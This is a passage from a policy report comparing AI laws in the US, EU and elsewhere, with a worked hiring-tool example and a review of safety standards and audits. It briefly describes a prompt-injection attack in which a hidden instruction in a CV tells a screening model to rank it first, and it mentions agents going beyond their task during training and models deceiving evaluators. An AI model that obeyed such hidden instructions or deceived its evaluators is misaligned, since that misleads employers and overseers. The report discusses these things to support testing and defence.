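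Some state lawsuits combine the two kinds of harm. Iowa's complaint about ChatGPT includes a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. The states also want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. They are seeking this restriction under consumer law, and no frontier statute contains it. A court may well decide that it goes beyond what is needed to correct misleading advertising.

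| Kind of law | Payment, fine or settlement so far | Position on the two cases in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | DoNotPay paid $193,000 | Nine state lawsuits and an FTC inquiry pending |
| Product liability | Character.AI and Google settled five cases | Cases against OpenAI pending, no verdict |
| Privacy | Luka fined €5 million | Claims over children's data pending |
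| Discrimination | iTutorGroup, an employer, paid $365,000 | Not involved |
| Computer misuse | None over the break-ins | No charges |
| Frontier rules | No fine announced | California inquiry; EU proceedings expected |

Four of the five older kinds of law have led somebody to pay, though the amounts were mostly small. One of those who paid, iTutorGroup, used hiring software but was not an AI company. In the two cases, only product liability has led to money for victims, through private settlements in which nobody had to admit fault. The older laws have a better record than the frontier rules, but they have been in force decades longer, and California's frontier act is less than a year old.

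Two cases show that both kinds of law have gaps, but not how large the gaps are. They became prominent because a family sued or a company made a disclosure, so they reveal little about harms that nobody noticed. Both are mainly American, and neither involved a catastrophe of the kind the frontier acts were written for. A count of fines and settlements also misses any accidents that safety frameworks prevented. California's first anonymised summary of incidents, due from January, should include events that never led to a lawsuit. It will probably omit the break-ins if the companies were right that they did not have to report them.

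## Which rules add up and which displace others

A company that builds or uses AI usually has to follow several of these laws at once, because most of them leave the others in force. Legislators normally specify whether a statute displaces other laws in a short clause near its end. A major open question in American AI law is whether Congress will pass a clause overriding the state frontier acts.

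### Clauses that keep other duties in force

California's SB 53 has a broad savings clause, a provision that leaves other legal duties in force. The law's duties are "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law" and do not limit anyone's existing rights or remedies. A developer that fully follows its published safety framework therefore has no automatic defence if a family sues over a chatbot's design or the FTC objects to its advertising. A jury might still treat the framework as evidence that the company took care.

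Several provisions of the EU AI Act keep other laws in force. The Act applies "without prejudice to the rules laid down by other Union legal acts" on consumer protection and product safety, and it leaves EU privacy law unchanged. Member states may also keep or adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers. The CE mark on a CV-ranking tool therefore shows only that its developer has declared that the tool meets the AI Act. An employer in Paris still needs a legal basis for processing the applications, and EU privacy law normally stops it from leaving rejections entirely to software.

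Two sets of duties can apply to the same system without requiring separate paperwork for each. The EU lets the maker of an AI medical device put the AI Act's documentation into the file that device law already requires, and go through one assessment for both. California goes further on incident reports. Its Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule at least as strict as the state's, and a developer can then choose to follow the federal rule instead. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rule also breaks California law. The option has little use until a mandatory federal rule exists.

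### Displacement within California and the EU

SB 53 overrides any city or county rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Los Angeles, for example, could not require its own safety plan from Anthropic. SB 53 would not override an ordinance on hiring tools, although other state laws might limit it.

The EU AI Act displaces much more. According to its preamble, member states may not restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems unless the Act authorises it, so France could not require a national licence before a CV-ranking tool goes on sale. The provision on workers is one of the exceptions. Congress is still debating roughly the question that the EU settled in 2024, which is how far states may set their own AI rules.

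EU sector law sometimes displaces the AI Act in turn. Makers of cars and aircraft mostly follow the safety laws for their sectors, and the Commission must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 extended this arrangement to industrial machinery. The maker of a factory robot now deals mainly with one set of rules, but how well those rules protect workers from a faulty AI component depends on how much of the AI Act the Commission carries over into them.

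Some EU provisions change who supervises a company but not its duties. National authorities normally supervise AI systems, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. When one company develops both the model and the system built on it, the AI Office supervises the system as well. The Omnibus strengthened this role but left some areas, including law enforcement and financial institutions, to national authorities. For example, if OpenAI sold a CV-ranking tool built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise both, but if another firm built the tool on OpenAI's model, a national authority would supervise the tool.

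### Attempts to displace state law without a statute

Valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can infer preemption when a company cannot obey both laws or when the state law obstructs the federal one. The United States has no federal frontier statute, so the state frontier acts have little federal law to conflict with.

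The first plan was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no national rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to strip it from a budget bill. President Trump then issued an order on 11 December 2025 that directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

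An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and the administration has not yet won a court ruling invalidating one. Colorado rewrote its AI law before a court decided the suit challenging it. In July 2026, the FTC sought comment on a draft policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt a statute like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the agency has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

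Political pressure has worked better. In February, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that HB 286, a frontier AI bill sponsored by a Republican, was "unfixable". The bill used the same compute threshold as California's. It had passed a House committee without dissent but then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

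### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026, Republican Representative Jay Obernolte and Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that paired preemption with federal duties. According to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), Trahan wrote that the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities had motivated her to support the draft.

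The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. It would not have affected state rules on the deployment, distribution, offering or use of AI, generally applicable laws, or common-law claims, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. In exchange, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents and undergo review by licensed outside reviewers every six months. These federal duties would also have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed them, so states could have regulated AI development again if Congress did nothing.

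*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) said the bipartisan draft would "federalize" the frontier acts of California, New York and Illinois. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) noted that the text did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Under the draft, state attorneys general could have enforced the federal version, but state legislators could not have strengthened it for three years.

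Trahan's office also listed laws that the draft would preempt outright, including AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. The federal transparency duties covered only frontier developers, so a small company would no longer have had to provide any summary. Her office counted this as a benefit for start-ups and open-source projects.

### Why building and using are hard to separate

The other law on the list was part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video that their products generate. Trahan's office placed that part among the laws on model development, although it looks like a rule about products already in use, which shows why the draft's boundary would have caused trouble. The draft would have had a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance instead.

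A company can add a watermark at several points. The simplest way is to attach a signed label to each finished file, which the software around the model can do without changing the model. The company can also change how the model generates output so that a detector finds a statistical pattern in it, or train an image model to put a hidden signal in every picture. It can satisfy the same law by labelling files when it runs a product or by training the model when it builds one.

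A court applying the June draft would have had to decide whether displacing a state law depended on what the law targeted or on how a company complied with it. If the method of compliance mattered, a company could help to defeat a state law by choosing to comply through training. If only the target mattered, a state could control training indirectly by demanding a result that only training can produce. This is a practical problem for open-weight models because people who run a model on their own computers can leave out the labelling software. A watermark that survives this has to be in the weights, so a state that wanted an effective rule would end up regulating how developers build models.

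Hiring rules are also hard to classify as rules on use or on development. Illinois forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. That is a rule on use, but the obvious remedy is for the vendor to retrain its tool. Colorado's new law makes developers tell employers what they know about a tool's training data, so the duty applies when the tool is supplied but concerns how it was developed. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court". They had reason to worry, since xAI has already sued over both Colorado's and California's AI laws, and an unclear boundary gives a company more to argue about even if it eventually loses.

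### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills containing most of the June package cleared the House Science Committee in July, and that the safety rules went into a separate bill. Obernolte and Trahan introduced that bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) used the American compute threshold of 10^26 operations but a different test for companies. It classed a developer as "large" if over three years it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A start-up with billions from investors and modest sales would probably have qualified, though it escapes the heaviest state duties. Large developers would have had to publish a framework and hire an auditor each year.

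Companies in a "very large" tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have needed a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate. The Commerce Secretary could have suspended a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days at first and then for renewable periods of up to 90 days. Ordinary violations could have cost up to $1 million a day each.

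The bill gave up the distinction between building and using. It barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

- disclosure about catastrophic risks;
- outside auditing and verification of how developers manage those risks;
- incident reporting.

States kept their general laws, their rules for deployers and users, their protections for minors and their control over what their own agencies buy. The list of preempted subjects did not include watermarking or ordinary training-data summaries, so California could have kept SB 942 and AB 2013. The list also left out employee protection, which mattered because the bill gave whistleblowers no channel for reporting violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

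This preemption was narrower than the June draft's, but it had no expiry date, and its wording left several problems. If California had argued that SB 53, in force since January, imposed nothing "new", it would probably have failed. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 and the New York and Illinois acts as targets, and the bill barred states from enforcing such laws as well as adopting them.

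The timing was worse, because the preemption section had no start date and would presumably have applied from enactment, while developers would have had at least a year to publish their first federal frameworks. If Congress had passed the bill in March 2027, California might have been unable to enforce its framework rules from that month, and no federal rule would have replaced them until March 2028.

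The bill could also have left models below the compute threshold with no frontier rules. The Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, so the federal duties would never have reached the Claude models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A state that wanted to cover those models would have faced the objection that catastrophic risk was now a federal subject. It could have replied that the bill defined catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models, and that these were not frontier models. The bill was clearer on incident reporting, because that subject covered safety incidents involving any "AI model". Colorado requires chatbot operators to report to the attorney general each year. That duty would have been safe where it protects minors, but a company that trains its own model could have challenged the rest.

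### Does the latest version still override state law?

The latest version of the FRONTIER Act would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in force. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of the revision, which replaces the July clause with this "floor preemption". Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast reported that she had not released the full text. By 4 December, Hashim and colleagues had written that neither the revision nor the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts would preempt stronger state laws, which they called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

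Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. The July bill, which has the stricter clause, is still pending in the House and will expire if it has not passed when the current Congress ends in January.

If federal law sets a floor, somebody has to decide which law is stronger. With a 72-hour federal deadline for reporting incidents, California's 15-day deadline would give way, but its whistleblower chapter would survive if the federal law gave employees less protection. Audits are harder to rank because Illinois requires a yearly check on whether a company followed its framework, while the July bill called for an outside organisation to judge whether the company's safeguards were good enough. A court could compare the laws clause by clause and end up with a mixture, or compare them as wholes, in which case one strong provision could preserve several weak ones. A careful bill would have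 to specify which method to use.

Other proposals still contain broader preemption. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are much the same subjects the July bill covers. The election has made such preemption less likely. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate. But President Trump can veto a bill, and at a debate on 1 December neither the state legislator nor the privacy advocate on the panel expected a comprehensive law within a year.

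### One national rule or state freedom

Supporters of a national rule argue that because a developer trains one model and offers it everywhere, the strictest large state can end up setting policy for people who never elected its legislators. The White House calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that state emergency offices lack.

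The second argument concerns cost. Broadband Breakfast reports that state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. At the December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave an example of conflicting demands: some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. CCIA's chief economist estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the figure depends almost entirely on the association's assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

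State AI rules do conflict in some fields, but frontier safety is not the best example, because the three state frontier acts are so alike that one framework can satisfy them all. Hiring rules differ far more from place to place, and they apply to ordinary employers with much smaller legal budgets. Both the June draft and the July bill in Congress would have unified the frontier rules, which were already the most uniform part of state AI law, and left most of the hiring rules in place.

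Supporters of states' freedom to regulate argue that states act when Congress does not. Doug Fiefia, the Republican behind Utah's HB 286, told the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and that states should keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while Washington handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft would turn the minimum set by state laws into a maximum. His group, Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and others wrote to Senate leaders in September asking for mandatory federal standards that let states go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026).

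A federal minimum that states can exceed answers the objection that Congress might replace strong rules with weak ones, but it does little for companies that want a single set of rules. To narrow that gap, EPIC's director, Alan Butler, suggested that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts in the usual way. If the federal law were strong enough, states would have less reason to add to it. This approach seems better for frontier models. Only three states and a handful of developers are involved, so complying with several laws is affordable, and the 2026 break-ins exposed gaps in SB 53 that a state could fix sooner than a divided federal government.

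### How other jurisdictions arrange the layers

South Korea, like the EU, puts its tiers in one statute. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers "high-impact" uses such as hiring and medical care, requires labels on generative AI, and adds safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A single statute gives everyone the same definitions and one set of rules about overlaps. Amending it can be awkward because changes to one tier lead to bargaining over the others. The EU, however, postponed its high-risk duties in 2026 without delaying those for general-purpose models.

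California uses separate statutes for frontier models, training data, watermarks and companion chatbots. Legislators can amend one without changing the others, but nobody has to check that they fit together. SB 53 and AB 2013, for example, cover different groups of developers.

The UK and China had no general frontier statute as of early 2026. The British government announced in 2024 that it would legislate for the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill. It relied on existing regulators and the AI Security Institute, which tests models by agreement with their developers. China regulates AI services through a series of specific measures that can be stricter than a frontier act. Companies must complete a security assessment and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public, and labelling rules have applied since September 2025. Those duties depend on whether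 a service reaches the public and could influence opinion, so they can cover small models as well as large ones.

### A hiring tool in Paris, Chicago and Los Angeles

Suppose an American developer with annual revenue of $20 billion trained a language model with 2 × 10^26 operations and released it in 2026. A separate screening firm pays for access to the model and builds a CV-ranking tool on it without retraining it. A retailer uses the tool to fill jobs in Paris, Chicago and Los Angeles. The screening firm launches a redesigned version of the tool just after the EU's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027.

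| Who owes it | December 2026 | January 2028 | January 2028, with a small open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, under EU law | General-purpose and systemic-risk duties | Same | Copyright policy and training summary |
| Developer, under Illinois law | No frontier duties yet | Framework, reports and yearly audit | None |
| Developer, under California law | Frontier duties; training-data summary | Same | Training-data summary |
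| Screening firm, for Paris | Privacy duties; must not infer emotions | High-risk developer duties as well | Same |
| Screening firm, for Chicago and Los Angeles | Possible liability for discrimination as the employer's agent | Same | Same |
| Retailer in Paris | Privacy, discrimination and labour law | High-risk deployer duties as well | Same |
| Retailer in Chicago | Notice to applicants; no discriminatory effect | Same | Same |
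| Retailer in Los Angeles | Discrimination law; records kept for four years | Notice and opt-out as well, if the tool largely replaces human judgement | Same |

The developer has duties because people in the EU and the two states can use its model, regardless of where the retailer has shops. New York's act will bind it from January 2027, although nobody in the example is hiring there. The retailer's duties depend on where it hires. In Paris, if it has at least 50 employees, French labour law requires it to consult its works council before introducing new technology such as this tool. The AI Act leaves that requirement in place.

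In December 2026, the Chicago shop therefore has AI duties under Illinois law that the developer of one of the world's most powerful models does not have. That changes during 2027, and by January 2028 the developer must have hired an auditor. In Paris, the change comes in December 2027 and affects the screening firm and the retailer, but only because of the redesign, since the 2026 version would have stayed exempt.

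Federal preemption would change only part of the table. If Congress had passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act, federal duties would have replaced most of the developer's frontier duties in Illinois and California. The training-data summary requirement and the state whistleblower rules would still have applied. Under the November revision, the developer would have to meet both the federal duties and any stronger state duties. Neither version would have changed the retailer's duties to applicants.

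### The same tool on a small open-weight model

Suppose the screening firm replaces the model with an open-weight one trained with 8 × 10^24 operations and published under a qualifying free licence. The frontier duties no longer apply in any jurisdiction, because the model is below both the European and the American compute thresholds. Its developer still needs a copyright policy and a training summary under EU law, and a summary under AB 2013. If the model had been trained with fewer than 10^23 operations and could do only a narrow range of tasks, the two EU duties would normally not apply either.

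The screening firm and the retailer keep all their duties. An applicant over 55 whom the tool ranks unfairly has the same rights whichever model produced the ranking, and the firm still has to test for age bias before selling the redesigned tool in France.

The firm's work may even become harder. The developer used to tell it about the model's limits, but now it has to find them itself, for instance by testing how the model handles Polish job titles. It probably runs the model on its own servers, so it also has to keep the logs and secure the system without the developer's help. If it retrained the model heavily enough to pass the EU's one-third threshold, here about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, it would also need a copyright policy and a training summary, in addition to meeting the requirements for the hiring tool.

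## Safety standards that suit ordinary and frontier AI alike

A CV-screening firm and a frontier developer follow different laws, but much of the work those laws require is similar. Both must work out what could go wrong, choose safeguards and check that the safeguards work. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed four safety standards for frontier models and called them "appropriate not only for frontier AI models":

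- assess the model's risks, especially its dangerous capabilities and how far people can control it;
- bring in outside experts to examine it;
- follow set rules that match the conditions of release to the assessed risk;
- watch for new information after release and respond to it.

Anderljung and colleagues extended the standards mainly to other foundation models, which would include the language model inside a CV tool but not a bank's small credit model. They wrote in one passage that the standards would "likely" suit current AI systems in general, and in another that parts of them would. Their main reason was that hardly any standards specific to frontier models existed in 2023, so the ones they could offer were general. That reason may stop applying, since they expected frontier standards to become more demanding and diverge from the rest.

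In a survey of 51 experts, 98% agreed that leading labs should assess risks before release, use outside auditors and monitor their models closely. The questions covered companies trying to build human-level AI, so the survey offers little evidence about banks or retailers. The case for applying these standards to them depends on what each standard involves in practice.

| Standard | Hiring or credit system: what goes in | What comes out | Frontier model: what goes in | What comes out |
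|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Past applications or loans, with outcomes | Error rates by group; list of likely harms | The model with its safeguards off; dangerous test tasks | Judgement of which severe harms it makes easier |
| Outside scrutiny | Records of whom the tool selected | Selection rates and impact ratios | Deep access to the model; weeks of expert testing | Report to the developer or regulator |
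| Release rules | Measured errors; limits chosen beforehand | Use, use with human review, or no use | Assessed capability; strength of safeguards | Open release, restricted access, or no release |
| Monitoring | Later outcomes; complaints | Correction or withdrawal | Misuse reports; new attack methods | Tighter safeguards, reassessment or withdrawal |

### Assessing risk

A bank that builds a credit model has thousands of past loans and knows who repaid, so it can test the model on loans it kept out of the training data. The harms are also familiar. The bank may lend to somebody who cannot repay or refuse somebody who would have repaid.

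Even so, the bank's records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Suppose the model approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants and 5% of those approved default. To learn how the other 2,000 would have behaved, the bank has to lend to some of them anyway. If it lends to a random 200 and 30 default, the model correctly rated this group as riskier, since 15% defaulted, but about 1,700 of the 2,000 would have repaid. The bank loses money on defaults, while applicants bear most of the harm from refusals, so a risk assessment has to count the refusals deliberately.

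Frontier developers have no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, so they measure a model's abilities, which come earlier in the chain that leads to harm. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to start testing saved copies of the model during training, because a dangerous ability could appear partway through and somebody could steal the model before release.

They also wanted developers to assess controllability, meaning how reliably a model does what its user or developer intends. The assessment covers whether the model invents facts, gives in to adversarial prompts or deceives evaluators. A simple credit model that outputs one number can hardly deceive anyone, so the bank only needs to assess its accuracy and resistance to errors. A CV tool built on a language model falls between the credit model and a frontier system. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text telling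 the model to rank that CV first, and the screening firm should test for this even though its product is far from the frontier.

Assessments of frontier and ordinary AI both need a comparison with what would happen without the system. For a frontier model, the baseline is what people could already do without it. For a hiring tool, it is the recruiter the tool replaces, who may be more or less biased than the software.

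### Outside scrutiny in numbers

Suppose a CV tool passes 45% of the applicants in one group to a recruiter and 30% of those in another. The auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one to get an impact ratio:

0.30 ÷ 0.45 = 0.67.

Under the "four-fifths rule", US federal agencies generally treat a ratio of pass rates below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination. The tool passed 45% of the first group, so it would have to pass 36% of the second to reach 0.8. The strength of the evidence also depends on the number of applicants. If the tool passes 450 people in one group of 1,000 and 300 in the other, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but if it passes nine and six in groups of 20, the ratio is the same and the gap could easily be due to chance.

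A frontier evaluation compares how people perform with and without the model. Suppose testers recruit 100 people with no laboratory training and set them a harmless task that resembles one step in making a pathogen. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the model. Four of the first 50 succeed (8%) and nine of the second 50 (18%). The success rate is more than twice as high with the model, but the difference of ten percentage points has a margin of error of about 13 points either way. The model may have made no difference, or it may have added more than 20 points.

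An auditor of a hiring tool can easily shrink the margin of error by using more of the employer's records, but each extra novice in the laboratory needs supervision, equipment and perhaps weeks of time. The frontier test also has no accepted equivalent of the hiring test's 0.8 threshold, because the acceptable amount of help depends on how many people would attempt the attack and how much damage a successful attack would do.

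Inconclusive results also call for different responses. A rejected applicant who sues with weak statistical evidence will probably lose. OpenAI, by contrast, tightened its controls when it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had Critical cyber capability. Such caution makes sense when one mistake could be catastrophic, but a bank that applied it to every uncertain result would never use a model.

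Anderljung and colleagues set much the same conditions for useful outside scrutiny of any model. Reviewers need expertise, enough access and time, and a way to get their results to the public or a regulator. They must also be able to check updates quickly. Auditors of hiring tools often lack enough access, because the employer commissions the audit while the vendor holds the training data and the software's inner workings.

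### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require outside audits of commercial hiring software. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The audits compare groups by sex and by race or ethnicity but not by age, so they would not reveal that the CV tool in the hiring example ranks people over 55 unfairly.

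About five months after the law took effect, 155 student investigators looked for audits from 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, reports that the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to job seekers. Among the 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time, they found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, or about 5% and 4%, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The students spent at most 30 minutes on each employer, so they may have missed some reports or notices.

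These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. Two employers could use the same CV-ranking tool, and only the one whose recruiters follow the ranking closely would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer ignored the law, fell outside it or used no such tool.

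Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 gives claimants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 over a year for one continuing violation. This reason became stronger in December 2025, when New York State expressly recognised discrimination claims based on a practice's effects, as National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains.

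The audits that employers did publish are hard to interpret. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 they could find from the law's first 16 months. They report that 96% of the ratios in Wright and colleagues' earlier sample were above 0.8, yet 53% of the audits they collected themselves had at least one ratio below it. Both can be true because each audit contains many ratios. If an audit had 20 ratios and each had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, the chance that at least one did would be 56%. Some low ratios are therefore probably noise, and an employer whose audit contains one can still truthfully say that almost all its ratios were above 0.8.

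Missing data is a bigger problem. Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change a result. Suppose an audit includes 200 applicants known to belong to a group, of whom the tool selected 60 (30%), and another 100 applicants of unknown race. If all 100 belonged to this group and the tool rejected every one, the true selection rate would be 60 out of 300, or 20%. If it selected every one, the rate would be 160 out of 300, or 53%. Measured against a 45% rate for the most selected group, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.44 to 1.19.

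On that extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. If the missing applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the share would fall to 28%. The 28% figure is more realistic, but it still means that many audits may be less reassuring than they look.

City officials did little to find such problems. In a December 2025 review of the law's first two years, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential ones, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison left out employers that had published nothing. State auditors also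 made test complaints to the city's hotline, which sent 75% of them to the wrong place.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, a consultancy that carries out these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the main findings agrees with DLA Piper's.

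Enforcement may become tougher. Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner in January 2026, has set up a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The department has also proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping consumer-protection liability by blaming their technology. However, its $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash in September concerned delivery workers' pay, not hiring tools.

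Connecticut's legislators drew on New York's law but left out the audit. From October 2027, employers there will have to tell applicants a tool's purpose, the data it analyses and the data's source, as National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes. Disclosure costs employers less than an audit, but applicants still cannot tell whether the tool treats people like them fairly.

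### Matching release to risk

New York's law requires an audit but sets no pass mark, and under the city's guidance employers need not act on the result. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.67 every year and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might break others. Outside scrutiny therefore achieves much less without a rule about what employers must do with the results.

The CV-screening firm could write such a rule before testing. For example, if a ratio based on enough applicants fell below 0.8, it would not sell the tool for ranking until it had found and fixed the cause. If the ratio was between 0.8 and 0.9, it would require a recruiter to read every rejected CV. Setting the limits in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result when a customer is waiting. Frontier developers' safety frameworks serve the same purpose, and the four risk levels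 proposed in 2023 are one example.

The rules trigger quite different safeguards, though. Restrictions on a hiring tool protect applicants from mistakes by the vendor and the employer, while restrictions on a frontier model mostly protect other people from a malicious customer or from the model itself. Checking a customer's identity doesn't protect applicants, because an employer that is who it claims to be can still discriminate. Human review, the usual safeguard in hiring, doesn't help when the person reviewing a frontier model's answer wants the harmful one.

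Some mistakes are also easier to correct than others. A bank that finds an error in its credit model can reconsider 500 loan refusals and apologise, although some of those people will already have lost the house they wanted to buy, but nobody can recall instructions for a weapon once a model has given them out. An ordinary system can reasonably start with a small pilot and improve with use, while a developer has to deal with a frontier model's worst risks before release.

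### Watching after release

A hiring tool can get worse without anybody changing it. If its developer trained it when a well-written CV was a sign of a careful applicant, its rankings will become less useful once most applicants write their CVs with chatbots. An employer can notice this by comparing the tool's scores with how new employees perform, or by recalculating the impact ratios every few months. A credit model needs the same attention when interest rates rise.

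Frontier models change less predictably after release because users and outside developers keep bringing out abilities that the tests missed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) has announced a mathematical proof that it says supports a security model of continuous monitoring and updating for AI systems. The proof extends the logic behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

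Monitoring has to catch much rarer events in frontier AI than in ordinary AI. An employer with 10,000 applications a month can spot a shift in selection rates within weeks, using only a spreadsheet. Suppose a frontier developer handles 100 million conversations a day, 100 of which are serious attempts to misuse its model. A detector that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest would raise about 100,000 alarms a day, of which 99 would be real. The developer needs further checks to sort the alarms, and it may have to act on suspicion.

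NIST plans to revise its general guidance on computer security incidents to cover attacks on AI systems, and may add a second part on misuse and malfunction, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Both parts could help a hospital as much as an AI company. A separate document would offer voluntary principles for highly capable agents that go beyond their task during training and evaluation, as happened in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. Few organisations outside the leading labs will need that document.

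### NIST's risk management framework

Three instruments turn most of these standards into instructions companies can follow. The broadest is NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which groups the work into four functions: govern (decide who is responsible), map (describe the system, its setting and the people it affects), measure (test it) and manage (act on the results and keep monitoring). The CV-screening firm would identify older applicants as a group at risk when mapping, calculate the impact ratios when measuring, and decide whether to fix or withdraw the tool as part of managing.

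NIST describes the framework as voluntary, not tied to any sector or use, and suitable for organisations of all sizes. It sets no limit on errors or bias, so a firm could follow every step and still decide that a ratio of 0.67 was acceptable. The Texas act nevertheless gives a defence to a company that finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's companion guide on generative AI. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they build national and international standards into their safety frameworks.

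NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies could still measure selection rates, but the new version may encourage this less. In April 2026, NIST also published a concept note for a version aimed at operators of critical infrastructure.

NIST's work now covers both ordinary and frontier AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports that one group in the agency's AI consortium is drafting testing standards, another is writing templates for documenting models and systems, and a third deals with chemical and biological security. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework for frontier models in August 2026. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported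 that the administration had not published it, so outsiders could not check how much it had in common with NIST's work.

There is little evidence that the NIST framework reduces harm. No published study appears to have compared error rates, complaints or accidents at companies that follow it and similar companies that do not. Such a study would be hard to do, because organisations adopt the framework to very different degrees and nobody certifies their compliance.

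### ISO/IEC 42001

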